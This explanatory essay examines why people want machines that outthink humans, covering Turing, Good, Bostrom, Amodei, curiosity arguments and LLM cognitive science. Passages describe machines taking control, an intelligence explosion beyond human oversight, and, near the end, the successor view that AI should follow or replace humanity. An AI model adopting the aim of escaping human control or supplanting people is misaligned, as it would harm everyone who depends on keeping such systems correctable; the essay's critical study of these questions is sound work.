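# Why build machines that outthink people? The motives and the case against

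## What outthinking people means and how it became a goal

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that he hoped "machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". The paper became a founding text of artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to build machines that behave intelligently. Companies and laboratories now aim for more than Turing's hope. They want machines that outthink people, which means doing better than the best people at intellectual tasks, whether in one field or in all. Supporters give very different reasons for building such machines, and not all of those reasons support building the same thing. Other people think the project is a mistake, or at least far too early.

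Turing gives almost no reason for the hope. His paper is about whether a machine could think, a question he replaces with one he finds easier to settle, whether a digital computer answering typed questions could pass for a human being. He works through nine objections, suggests teaching a simple "child" machine instead of programming an adult one, and states the hope only in his second-last paragraph. He then turns immediately to where to begin, saying that many people would start with chess, while others would give the machine good sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child. He would try both. Earlier he admits to having no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature" that machines could think, and he barely touches the question of whether anyone ought to build them.

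He comes closest to it in two of his replies. Some believers might object that only God can create souls, and Turing answers that the builder of a thinking machine usurps God's power no more than a parent does. This defends the builder against a charge of irreverence but gives no reason to build. He also considers the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing finds this too flimsy to need refuting and recommends consolation instead. The objection does fail to show that such machines are impossible, since dreadful things do happen. But Turing does not discuss whether the same premise could support the conclusion that people should not build them.

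### From competing to taking control

In a talk of about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do "trying to understand what the machines were trying ...". Since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, he expected that machine thinking would "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which people had long ago destroyed most of their machines after someone argued that machines were evolving and might supplant them.

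In 1950 Turing hoped for machines that would compete with people, and in 1951 he expected machines that would surpass them. People may not be able to build the first kind without also getting the second. In his 1950 paper, Turing estimates that the parts of a computer that correspond to nerve cells work about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do. He treats this as a margin of safety to cover the speed a clumsy program might waste, but with a better program the extra speed would put the machine ahead of people. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added that a machine that outthinks people could design even better machines. Turing expected people to lose control but left open whether he would welcome it.

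Turing does give a reason of sorts in his other talk from that time, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He concedes that a machine that thought more intelligently than people would leave them "greatly humbled" as a species, even if they could keep it subservient by switching off the power at the right moments. If the danger comes at all, he says, it will almost certainly come within the next millennium. He ends by saying that the attempt to make a thinking machine "will help us greatly in finding ...". This is a reason to *try* to build a machine that thinks, but not a reason to build one that thinks better than its makers. People might learn a good deal about their own minds from a failed attempt, or from a machine no cleverer than a schoolchild.

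Historians disagree about what else may have motivated Turing. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, quotes him telling *The Times* in 1949 that his university wanted to investigate the possibilities of machines "for their own sake", and writing to the cybernetician Ross Ashby in 1946 that models of the brain interested him more than practical computing. Both remarks suggest curiosity, but Gonçalves's own explanation is political. In a 1947 lecture, Turing divided the people around a computer into "masters", who plan its work, and "servants", who feed it with cards, and predicted that the machine would take over from both. He warned that the masters might resist by surrounding their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish". Gonçalves concludes that Turing's talk of machines outstripping us was satire meant to serve a political hope, that machines would surpass the intellectuals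 who guarded their positions, turn them into ordinary people and spread power more evenly.

Other readers interpret the tone differently. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the passages about machines taking control "comic-strip stuff", and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" with a serious edge, as Gonçalves reports. The 1947 lecture is good evidence that Turing distrusted the masters, but weaker evidence about the 1950 sentence, which mentions neither jobs nor power. In the same 1950 paper, though, he does remark that intellectual people are especially attached to human superiority. Satire may well have been one of his motives, but he never said so outright, so the question will probably stay open. The political hope has been a poor forecast so far. Gonçalves himself observes that the power of machine intelligence seems to be gathering in a few hands.

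### Purely intellectual fields

Turing did not define "purely intellectual", but the rules of his test suggest what he meant. The judge communicates with the contestants by teleprinter, cannot see or touch them, and may not ask for practical demonstrations. Turing set these limits because he wanted a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities and saw no sense in penalising a man "for losing in a race against an aeroplane". A purely intellectual field, then, is one whose product is a piece of thinking, such as a proof, a chess game or a philosophical argument. As a rough test, the finished product could be sent by teleprinter with nothing left to do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge describes a chess position with three pieces on the board, and after fifteen seconds the machine types a rook move that ends the game in checkmate.

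Proving a theorem passes this check because a correct proof needs no laboratory work to complete it. Curing a disease does not, because after someone thinks of a likely cause and a likely drug, people still have to make the compound, test it on cells, animals and volunteers, wait for the results, manufacture it and get it to patients. A better thinker would pick better compounds and waste fewer trials, but each trial would still last as long as the illness takes to respond.

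Outthinking people therefore means different things in medicine and mathematics. In medicine, a machine that thinks better improves one input among several, and the value of that improvement can be judged by patients' health. In mathematics, such a machine does nearly everything mathematicians do, except perhaps understand the result, and there is often no outcome comparable to patients' health by which to judge the gain. Many fields fall between the two. A computer program is a text, for example, but people mostly want it for what it does when it runs. Gonçalves recounts that Turing told *The Times* in 1949 that he did not think one could "draw the line about sonnets" either, and it is hard to say how much of a sonnet is thinking.

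Few people mind that cranes can lift more than they can, but thinking seems to be different. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI "gets closer to our skin than other technologies" because it aims at machines with a feature central to how human beings see themselves. Turing cared to reproduce only that human feature. In the May 1951 broadcast, he hoped that nobody would put great effort into giving machines the shape of the human body. He thought such efforts were futile and their results likely to have the unpleasant quality of artificial flowers.

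### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Some builders want to beat people at one task, such as playing chess or predicting the structure of a protein. They need only a specialised system, which is built for one kind of task and has no general ability. Others want to surpass people at everything. Their goal is usually called superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Still others want to build something useful, and it happens to surpass people. For example, engineers built the computers of 1950 to do calculations, not to defeat human clerks. Yet Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be the machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

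These aims differ in what each builder would count as failure. A programmer who set out to beat the world chess champion has failed if the machine loses, however much everyone learned from it. Someone who makes a calculator that is slower than the fastest clerk but costs a hundredth as much has succeeded. If a machine designed excellent drugs but was hopeless at history and philosophy, a hospital would be delighted with it, but someone who wants superintelligence would not be satisfied. People who confuse these aims treat the record of a specialised system as a reason to build a superintelligence, but that step needs a separate argument.

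By December 2026 machines had surpassed the best people in some purely intellectual work. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. But nobody had yet built a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field.

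### Wanting the machine and wanting what it brings

Someone who takes a bus across town to see a friend wants the ride for the sake of the visit, and would give it up without regret if the friend moved in next door. The ride has instrumental value, which comes from what it brings about, while the friend's company has final value, because it is wanted as an end in itself.

A person who wants a superior machine for the cures it might find values it as a means, and should be content to do without it if ordinary research found the same cures as quickly. Someone who thinks a greater mind would be good in itself could not accept that exchange. Turing's remark about finding out how we think is a mixed case, because knowledge of our own minds may well be valuable for its own sake, but the machine is still only a means of getting it.

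A motive, which moves someone to act, also differs from a justification, which would make the act right. A surgeon may operate mainly for the fee and still be right to operate if the patient needs it, and a devoted parent may give a child the wrong medicine. If Gonçalves is right about the satire, he has found one of Turing's motives. That doesn't settle whether humbling the intellectuals would justify building machines that might take control of everybody, and Turing never argued that it would.

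The distinction also counts against Turing's treatment of his opponents. In a 1948 report, which Gonçalves quotes, he listed objections to intelligent machinery, including an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He added that those who did admit the possibility all agreed that it "would be very disagreeable". He then dismissed the objection as "purely emotional" and not really needing refutation. He may have been right about why people objected, but people who object out of fear can still have a good argument. If everyone agrees that an outcome would be disagreeable, the people building the machines should explain why they are working towards it.

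Since Turing's time people have offered four main reasons for building machines that outthink us:

- Such machines might bring cures, a stable climate and other practical benefits sooner than people could achieve them alone.
- They might answer questions that people cannot, and knowing the answers may be worthwhile even if nobody ever uses them.
- Minds greater than ours might have final value, and on what some call the successor view it would be good for such minds to follow humanity or even replace it.
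- Whoever builds them may gain prestige or profit, or keep a rival from getting there first, which explains a great deal of what companies and governments do whether or not it justifies any of it.

Two groups oppose the goal of building machines that outthink people. Advocates of augmentation want machines that extend what people can think and do, and object to machines that think for them. Others hold that nobody should build a machine that outthinks people in general until its builders have shown that it is safe.

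## The case from medicine, climate and other practical benefits

The most familiar reason for building a machine that outthinks people is that it could cure cancer, end poverty or make clean energy cheap. People are already working on these problems, so anyone who gives this reason has to explain why a better thinker would solve them sooner, and why one machine would help with so many different problems. I. J. Good gave the best-known explanation.

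### The last invention

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument then runs:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any person can, so it could design machines better than itself.
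3. Those machines would design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore "the last invention that man need ever make".

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains the reasoning behind step 2 in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first machine, designing it was within human ability. A machine that designs better than any human can go beyond that ability, so it can design something better than itself, and so can each machine that follows.

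Good does not show how large each improvement would be. If every machine were 10 per cent better than the last, the newest would be more than a hundred times as good as the first after fifty rounds. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, performance would level off about 21 per cent above the starting point. For an explosion, Good has to assume that the gains do not shrink too quickly. Someone also has to build each design, and a chip factory takes years to construct however good the design is.

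People who want a malaria vaccine and people who want cheap solar power normally compete for money and scientists. If Good is right, both groups should back the same project, because a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work would be better at both jobs.

Good wrote that the machine is the last invention people need make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Chalmers ends his quotation just before those words. Without them, Good's conclusion describes what the machine could do, which may be very different from what it would do for us.

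### Bostrom's list, and his reason for haste

Good also claimed that human survival depended on building such a machine early, though his abstract does not say what it would save people from. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed benefits of superintelligence and gave a reason to hurry. He found it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. He thought it could eliminate disease, poverty, environmental destruction and other unnecessary suffering, and could stop and reverse ageing. He also thought it could work out what results different policies would have, and help people increase their own intellectual and emotional capacities.

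Many of these benefits depend on a second invention, advanced nanotechnology, which would manufacture things molecule by molecule. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop it and use it against disease and pollution, so the benefits would require a great deal of new equipment as well as intelligence. He also expected the superintelligence to be able to develop weapons that could disarm a nuclear power.

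He wants superintelligence soon mainly because it could protect people from other dangerous technologies, and cures have little to do with it. If superintelligence is possible, he argues, somebody will probably build it eventually, so people will have to face its dangers whatever they do. But they can influence the order in which dangers arrive. Suppose people have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence, and a 90 per cent chance of surviving advanced nanotechnology without its help. If nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive both, and their chance is 72 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and then protects them from nanotechnology, their chance stays at 80 per cent.

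These numbers are invented, but superintelligence should come first whatever the numbers are, provided that it is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. That assumption is the weak point. If the extra years allowed builders to raise the 80 per cent to 95, waiting would be better, because it would give people a chance of about 86 per cent. Bostrom concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", and those two demands can conflict.

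### How fast minds might speed up biology

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a much fuller account than Bostrom does of how a clever machine would find a cure. Amodei once worked as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can work on a task for weeks. It has no body, but it can direct people and operate laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

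He does not expect this country to cure everything in a week. Cells grow at their own speed, many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and sometimes the data are missing. Particle physicists, he points out, already have plenty of ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. Extra intelligence helps only where a shortage of it is holding people back, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

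He thinks it often is in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because it would do nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing new methods. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years' worth of progress.

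He admits that the figure of ten is a guess, but he gives reasons for it. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but nobody saw that it could edit genes for another 25 years. Both facts have other explanations, though. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better colleagues for the next. And biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does in bacteria, which a cleverer biologist would also have had to run.

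Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in ten, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both would be a hundredfold speed-up. He reasons that many experiments can run side by side, but each still takes a certain time. Similarly, a baker with a hundred ovens can bake a hundred loaves at once, but each loaf takes as long to bake as it would in a single oven.

Amodei doesn't think clinical trials have to ruin his schedule, because he blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients. When a drug works very well, trials can be smaller and approval faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thinks about a year per drug would be compatible with his forecast. His argument is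 weaker for slow diseases. To show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until some of the untreated volunteers fall ill, unless they find a reliable early sign of the disease.

The results he considers likely include preventing Alzheimer's, curing most mental illness, extending the human lifespan to about 150 years, and cutting deaths from cancer by 95 per cent or more. He supports the cancer forecast by pointing out that death rates have been dropping by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace they would fall by about 87 per cent in a century, and a fall of 95 per cent would take nearly 150 years. So even a century of normal progress squeezed into a decade would fall short of his forecast, and AI would have to improve on the trend as well as speed it up.

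He gives climate one paragraph, in a part of the essay about poor countries, which he expects climate change to hurt most. He thinks AI will improve carbon removal, clean energy and lab-grown meat, and so make it much cheaper to limit warming. Lower costs could also ease disputes between governments over who should pay for cutting emissions. But he offers no estimate like the tenfold one for biology. He also observes that new medicines generally get used once they exist, while regulation and misplaced fears have held back other technologies that work. One of his examples is nuclear power, which suggests that better energy technology may not be enough.

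### What Amodei added in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated his definition of powerful AI and still expected a century of progress in a decade, but he gave much more weight to Good's loop. In 2024 he had rejected the idea that machines would build on their own intelligence and solve everything almost at once. By 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its successors, and he thought one generation might build the next by itself within one or two years. The two positions are compatible because an AI company can test a new program much faster than a hospital can test a new drug, so machines might improve very quickly while medicine lagged behind.

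Most of the essay is about danger. Amodei worries about AI systems with hostile goals, about terrorists and dictators who might use obedient ones, and about mass unemployment. He also worries about rapid progress, including in medicine. If scientists learned within a few years how to make people more intelligent, he says, they might also make them less stable or more power-hungry. He still calls the idea of stopping AI development "fundamentally untenable", because others would continue. By June, he wanted governments to block the release of models that fail high safety standards (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

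### What the companies say their machines are for

The leading companies all describe machines that outthink people as a means to other goals. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said its mission was to ensure that such systems benefit all of humanity. Demis Hassabis, a founder of what is now Google DeepMind, used to describe the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. When Microsoft set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, its head, Mustafa Suleyman, promised a "humanist" superintelligence that would serve people, and named medicine and clean energy among its uses.

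In the filing for its 2026 public share offering, Anthropic cited AI's ability to "improve how humans live" (CBS News, *Anthropic files for IPO*, 2026). Amodei went further in a video for investors (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026). Reece (*Disease relics*, 2026) quotes him as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

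That is bolder than the 2024 essay, in which the five to ten years began only once powerful AI existed. In that essay he also expected that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and he worried that AI companies could sound like propagandists when they talked about benefits. A company selling shares has an interest in such forecasts, so his making them is weak evidence that they are right, though they may be. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, three months before the video, Amodei called failure to deliver the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own.

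The companies also expect to make money from the cures. Anthropic says its product Claude Science can lead to breakthroughs in finding new drugs, and CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (2026) cites experts who think the business could be lucrative.

### The price of delay

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei spoke about a treatment that had come too late for his father (Singh, 2026, *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). Many families have a similar story. Bostrom (2026) estimates in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. This is about 62 million a year, close to the United Nations' estimate of all deaths in the world.

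Supporters can make this argument even if they expect a superintelligence to save only some of these people, and none in its first year. Suppose its cures arrived slowly but in the end prevented a tenth of the deaths. Finishing the machine a year late would delay every cure by a year, which would eventually lead to about six million more deaths, or 17,000 for each day of delay.

Bostrom thinks the gain for each person could be enormous. In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any given year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level permanently, people would live for about 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). He concludes that people alive today should accept a considerable risk of disaster for a gain that large. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that nobody has asked those people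 whether they accept the risk.

The number of deaths shows how much is at stake, but a delay would not necessarily cause all of that loss, because ordinary medical research might find some of the cures anyway.

### Wanting the machine only as a means

The practical case rests on three claims. An end to disease would be very good, a machine that outthinks people would bring it closer, and nothing else would bring it as close at a similar cost. Good and Bostrom argue almost entirely for the second claim. Bostrom's statement that a superintelligence could help with any problem is a reason to think that it would be enough, but does not show that people need it. They would not need it if something simpler would do, and Bostrom himself allows that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible.

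Amodei regards AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein structures, as proof that AI can beat decades of human effort on an important problem. But he thinks the great speed-up in biology will come only from machines that do the whole of a biologist's job, and he wants them to be no more capable than that job requires. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* quotes him telling an interviewer, "You don't have to have the full Machine God." He doubted that such a being would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses, because it too would have to wait for experiments.

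If other means would deliver the same benefits, those benefits are no reason to build a superintelligence. Usually, though, the alternative would be somewhat slower or less complete, and then only the difference counts in favour of building one. If a superintelligence would cure a disease in ten years and specialised systems would take twelve, the benefit of building it is a cure two years sooner. Supporters can reply with Good's argument that a general machine would deal with every problem at once, including problems that nobody has foreseen and that no specialised system is being built to solve. That is a real advantage, though its size depends on how many such problems there are.

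*Scientists in silico?* (2017) records that the British computer pioneer Bertram Bowden once joked that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Supporters can reasonably reply that a human brain needs twenty years or more of schooling and nobody can copy it, whereas Bostrom points out that another copy of an artificial mind would cost almost nothing beyond the hardware. But this is a reason to build machines that are quick and cheap, and they can be both without being more intelligent than the people they work for.

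## The case from curiosity and knowledge for its own sake

Some people would want a machine that outthinks them even if it never cured anyone, because they are curious. They argue that the truth is worth having whoever or whatever finds it, and that people learn how minds work by building one.

### Truth, whoever finds it

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results that its AI had produced, which angered many mathematicians. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on 29 October in an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026). He said that, on net, "the world deserves to understand how the universe works" (Landymore, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, 2026). He also said that "Humanity deserves fundamental knowledge" and added that nobody should hold back a major discovery (TechRadar, *Sam Altman says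 OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*).

Someone who has made a discovery may well have a duty to share it, but that duty isn't a reason to seek discoveries, just as the duty to return a lost wallet isn't a reason to go looking for one. Altman used his argument to justify both sharing and seeking, since he also said that the work must continue. To justify seeking, he also needs to claim that the knowledge is worth what it costs. By Landymore's account, OpenAI spent about $10 million and ran 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve a single problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The same money would pay a hundred mathematicians $100,000 each for a year, though they might well have failed to solve it.

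The computer scientist Scott Aaronson shares Altman's view that it doesn't matter who finds the answer. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he writes that anyone may try to solve an open mathematical problem, "even a hated corporation". He knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he is sure some uses would follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in them. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls mathematics "a fundamental science" and mentions applications in the same sentence. Both Aaronson and OpenAI add a practical reason to the appeal to knowledge. To test whether curiosity alone can justify the work, we have to suppose the applications never come.

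### Why knowledge might be good in itself

Aristotle began his *Metaphysics* by saying that all people by nature desire to know. Most people do, but wanting something does not make it good. The philosopher W. D. Ross offered a better argument for the value of knowledge in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagined two worlds with equal amounts of virtue and pleasure, but in one, people understood the laws of nature far better. He thought nobody could doubt that this world was better. Since the extra understanding makes nobody happier or more virtuous, it seems to be valuable for its own sake.

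Ross's two worlds are hard to imagine properly, though. Understanding nature is so useful in our own world that we may favour it out of habit, even when Ross tells us it brings no extra pleasure. Some knowledge also seems to have no value at all. Few people would think someone's life had gone better because they knew how many grains of sand lay on a certain beach.

Defenders of knowledge usually reply that general and explanatory knowledge, such as a law of motion that covers every falling object, is worth more than a count of the sand on one beach one afternoon. This reply supports the case for a machine that discovers deep theorems, but it also means that producing many results does not by itself count for much.

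### Who has to know

If knowledge is good in itself, the goodness could lie in the truth, in someone's knowing it, or in someone's understanding it. It can hardly lie in the truth alone, because discovering a truth about prime numbers changes only who knows it. There were infinitely many primes before Euclid proved it, and there would have been just as many if nobody ever had.

Perhaps the important thing is that somebody knows. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a guide with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa will get travellers there as well as a guide who knows the way. He suggests that knowledge is still better because reasons hold it in place, whereas a correct opinion is easily lost. A formal proof, in which a computer can check every step, provides such reasons. Anyone with good grounds to trust the checker can know that a theorem is true without following the proof,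 just as most of us know how far away the Sun is without having measured it.

If knowing is what counts, a machine that makes discoveries is very valuable, because everyone can know its results on the day they appear. But the gain may be small for the people who care most. One of OpenAI's results shows, roughly, that tossing coins doesn't let a computer with very little working memory solve any more problems. Aaronson says this was never seriously doubted, although a community of researchers was trying to prove it. The proof turned their confident belief into knowledge, but most of them presumably also wanted to know why it was true.

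The philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig argued in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003) that understanding has a value of its own, which knowledge lacks. For example, a child who hears from a teacher that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees knows that they do, while a child who draws a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side, can see why. The three angles at that corner match the three angles of the triangle, and together they make a straight line. The second child can also work out that the angles of a four-sided figure add up to 360 degrees by cutting it into two triangles.

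Mathematicians value proofs partly for the understanding they give. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, say that a good proof shows how the conclusion comes about and which steps are difficult, so that readers can judge where else the method might succeed. They write that "validity is only one component of value" and warn that an AI trained only to be formally correct could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give far less insight than expected.

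If the value lies in understanding, a machine's discovery is worth little until people have learned from it. Altman said that the world deserves to *understand*, and publishing a proof does not achieve that. Aaronson reported the day after the release that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human being. That could change, and a machine might help by explaining them. But then the best machine for the purpose would be an excellent teacher, which need not be the greatest discoverer. A machine might also understand its own results. Whether that would be good even if no person ever did depends on whether the machine's mind matters in itself.

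None of these views gives much reason to hurry. If a theorem arrives ten years late, some people die without knowing it, which is a loss if Ross is right, but a much smaller one than the deaths caused by a cure arriving ten years late. Curiosity is also a poor reason to build a machine that might kill everyone, because there might be no one left to know the answers. The case for building one is stronger for questions people could never answer without it, because waiting for human mathematicians would then achieve nothing.

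### Building a mind to understand minds

In his 1951 broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing hoped that trying to make a thinking machine would help us find out how we think. But he also compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, which will grow "whether one understands or not". If programs are like seeds, someone might grow a mind and learn almost nothing about how it works.

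John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wanted to understand intelligence in general more than human intelligence. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he says that most AI research studies the problems that the world presents to intelligence, and can use methods that people do not. He adds that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do a task as well as a person, its designers do not understand the mechanisms required to do it efficiently.

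Chess programs failed McCarthy's test. Researchers had called chess the fruit fly of AI because they hoped to learn about thinking from it, as geneticists had learned about inheritance from fruit flies. McCarthy complained that competition and commerce took over instead, as if geneticists had held fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. A program that examines 200 million positions a second can beat the world champion, but we learn little from it about how the champion chooses a move after examining far fewer.

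Cognitive scientists have since taken up the hope with large networks trained on huge amounts of text. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) ask when a network that behaves like a person can also explain why people behave that way. They argue that a good match in behavior is never enough by itself. Researchers also have to say which part of the network is supposed to correspond to what in the person, and compare networks that differ in known ways to see which features produce the match.

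### What large networks have explained so far

The matches are often impressive. People are quicker to say that 9 is larger than 2 than that 9 is larger than 8, as if they were comparing positions on a mental number line. Shah and colleagues describe research that found the same effect in language models. Other researchers have used such models to predict at what age children learn particular words. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) makes the hopeful case that models learn differently from children but often arrive at representations that resemble ours.

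Researchers can also look inside a network and change it, which they can rarely do with a person. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that some artificial neurons respond to specific concepts, and that models contain circuits that carry out several steps of reasoning with symbols. It also describes failures that show models think differently from us. Even so, one success can overturn a theory. For example, chatbots are strong evidence against the claim that only a creature with a body can learn to use language fluently.

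The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and his colleagues trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted people's choices better than every model psychologists had designed for a particular task. But *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. A model can predict people's choices correctly without explaining why they make them.

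A later comparison, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), supports the objection. It scored models by the probability they gave to the choices people made. Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model from Meta, scored so close to Centaur that the gap could easily have been chance. Its score implies that it typically gave those choices about 3 per cent less probability than Centaur did. If a general-purpose model predicts people nearly as well, good prediction is weak evidence that Centaur works the way people do.

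Research on reading gives a more direct reason to doubt that greater ability brings more understanding. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. In base 2, a word with a one-in-two chance scores 1 and a word with a one-in-1,024 chance scores 10. People tend to read high-surprisal words more slowly, yet Shah and colleagues report that larger models do not necessarily predict reading times better. One likely reason is that larger models retain so much text that they seldom give high surprisal to words that slow a person down. A 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, cited in *CogGym* (2026), is titled "To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman".

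In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, Popescu-Belis (2026) makes a linguist's version of McCarthy's complaint, concluding that language technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how people process language. Children hear at most a few thousand words a day in their first years, while the largest models train on as much text as the greatest public libraries hold. Training also takes gigawatt-hours of energy, whereas a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day and would need more than 2,700 years to use a single gigawatt-hour. By McCarthy's test, the builders still lack the mechanism that lets a child learn language from so few words.

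So large networks have shown that some abilities can arise in ways few people expected, but researchers have not yet learned much from them about how people think. They might learn more by using the networks as Shah and colleagues recommend. If a network trained on only as many words as a child encounters made children's mistakes, and an otherwise identical network trained on a library did not, the amount of language would be a likely cause of the mistakes. Neither network would have to outthink anyone, and the first would be more useful because its training was limited.

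Curiosity about human minds is therefore a reason to build modest machines. Someone who wants to study minds greater than ours needs one to study, and building it might be the only way to get one. A superintelligence might also work out how the brain thinks and tell us, but we would then be learning from its research, and might have learned very little from building it.

### Hinton and the pull of discovery

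Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades developing the kind of networks behind today's AI, told Nick Bostrom at a Royal Society meeting in 2015 that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" (*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, The New Yorker, 2015). He was echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb and said that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

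Hinton was describing his motive and did not claim that it justified the research. The sweetness he meant is the thrill of finding a result, which differs from the value of knowing it because anyone can share the knowledge. The thrill goes mostly to the finder, while the risks of this particular discovery fall on everybody.

He has since changed his tone. When he left Google in 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he no longer quoted Oppenheimer's line and that part of him regretted his life's work. In January 2024, aged 76, he joked to students in Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly, since he would "die before the end" (Galchen, 2024, *Are We Doomed?*). He already doubted in 2015 that people could control such machines, remarking that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. The biggest change was in how soon he thought the danger would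 come, since in 2015 he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070.

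## The case that minds greater than ours are good in themselves

Hinton fears the machines his research helped make possible. People who hold the successor view expect the same machines but would be glad to see them follow humanity, or even replace it. Their goal is to create a superior mind, and they consider any cures it might find an added benefit.

### From *Mind Children* to the worthy successor

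In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots as intelligent as people would be common within fifty years. He thought of them as our children because they would inherit our culture, though not our genes. They would work for us for a while and then leave to seek their own fortunes, while we, like aged parents, would "silently fade away". He also imagined that people could join the robots by having a robot surgeon copy their brains into a computer, one thin layer at a time, while they stayed awake.

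Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, expected a war over godlike machines, which he called "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would fight to prevent it, and billions of people would die. He still leaned towards the Cosmists, because he thought stopping at the human level would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.

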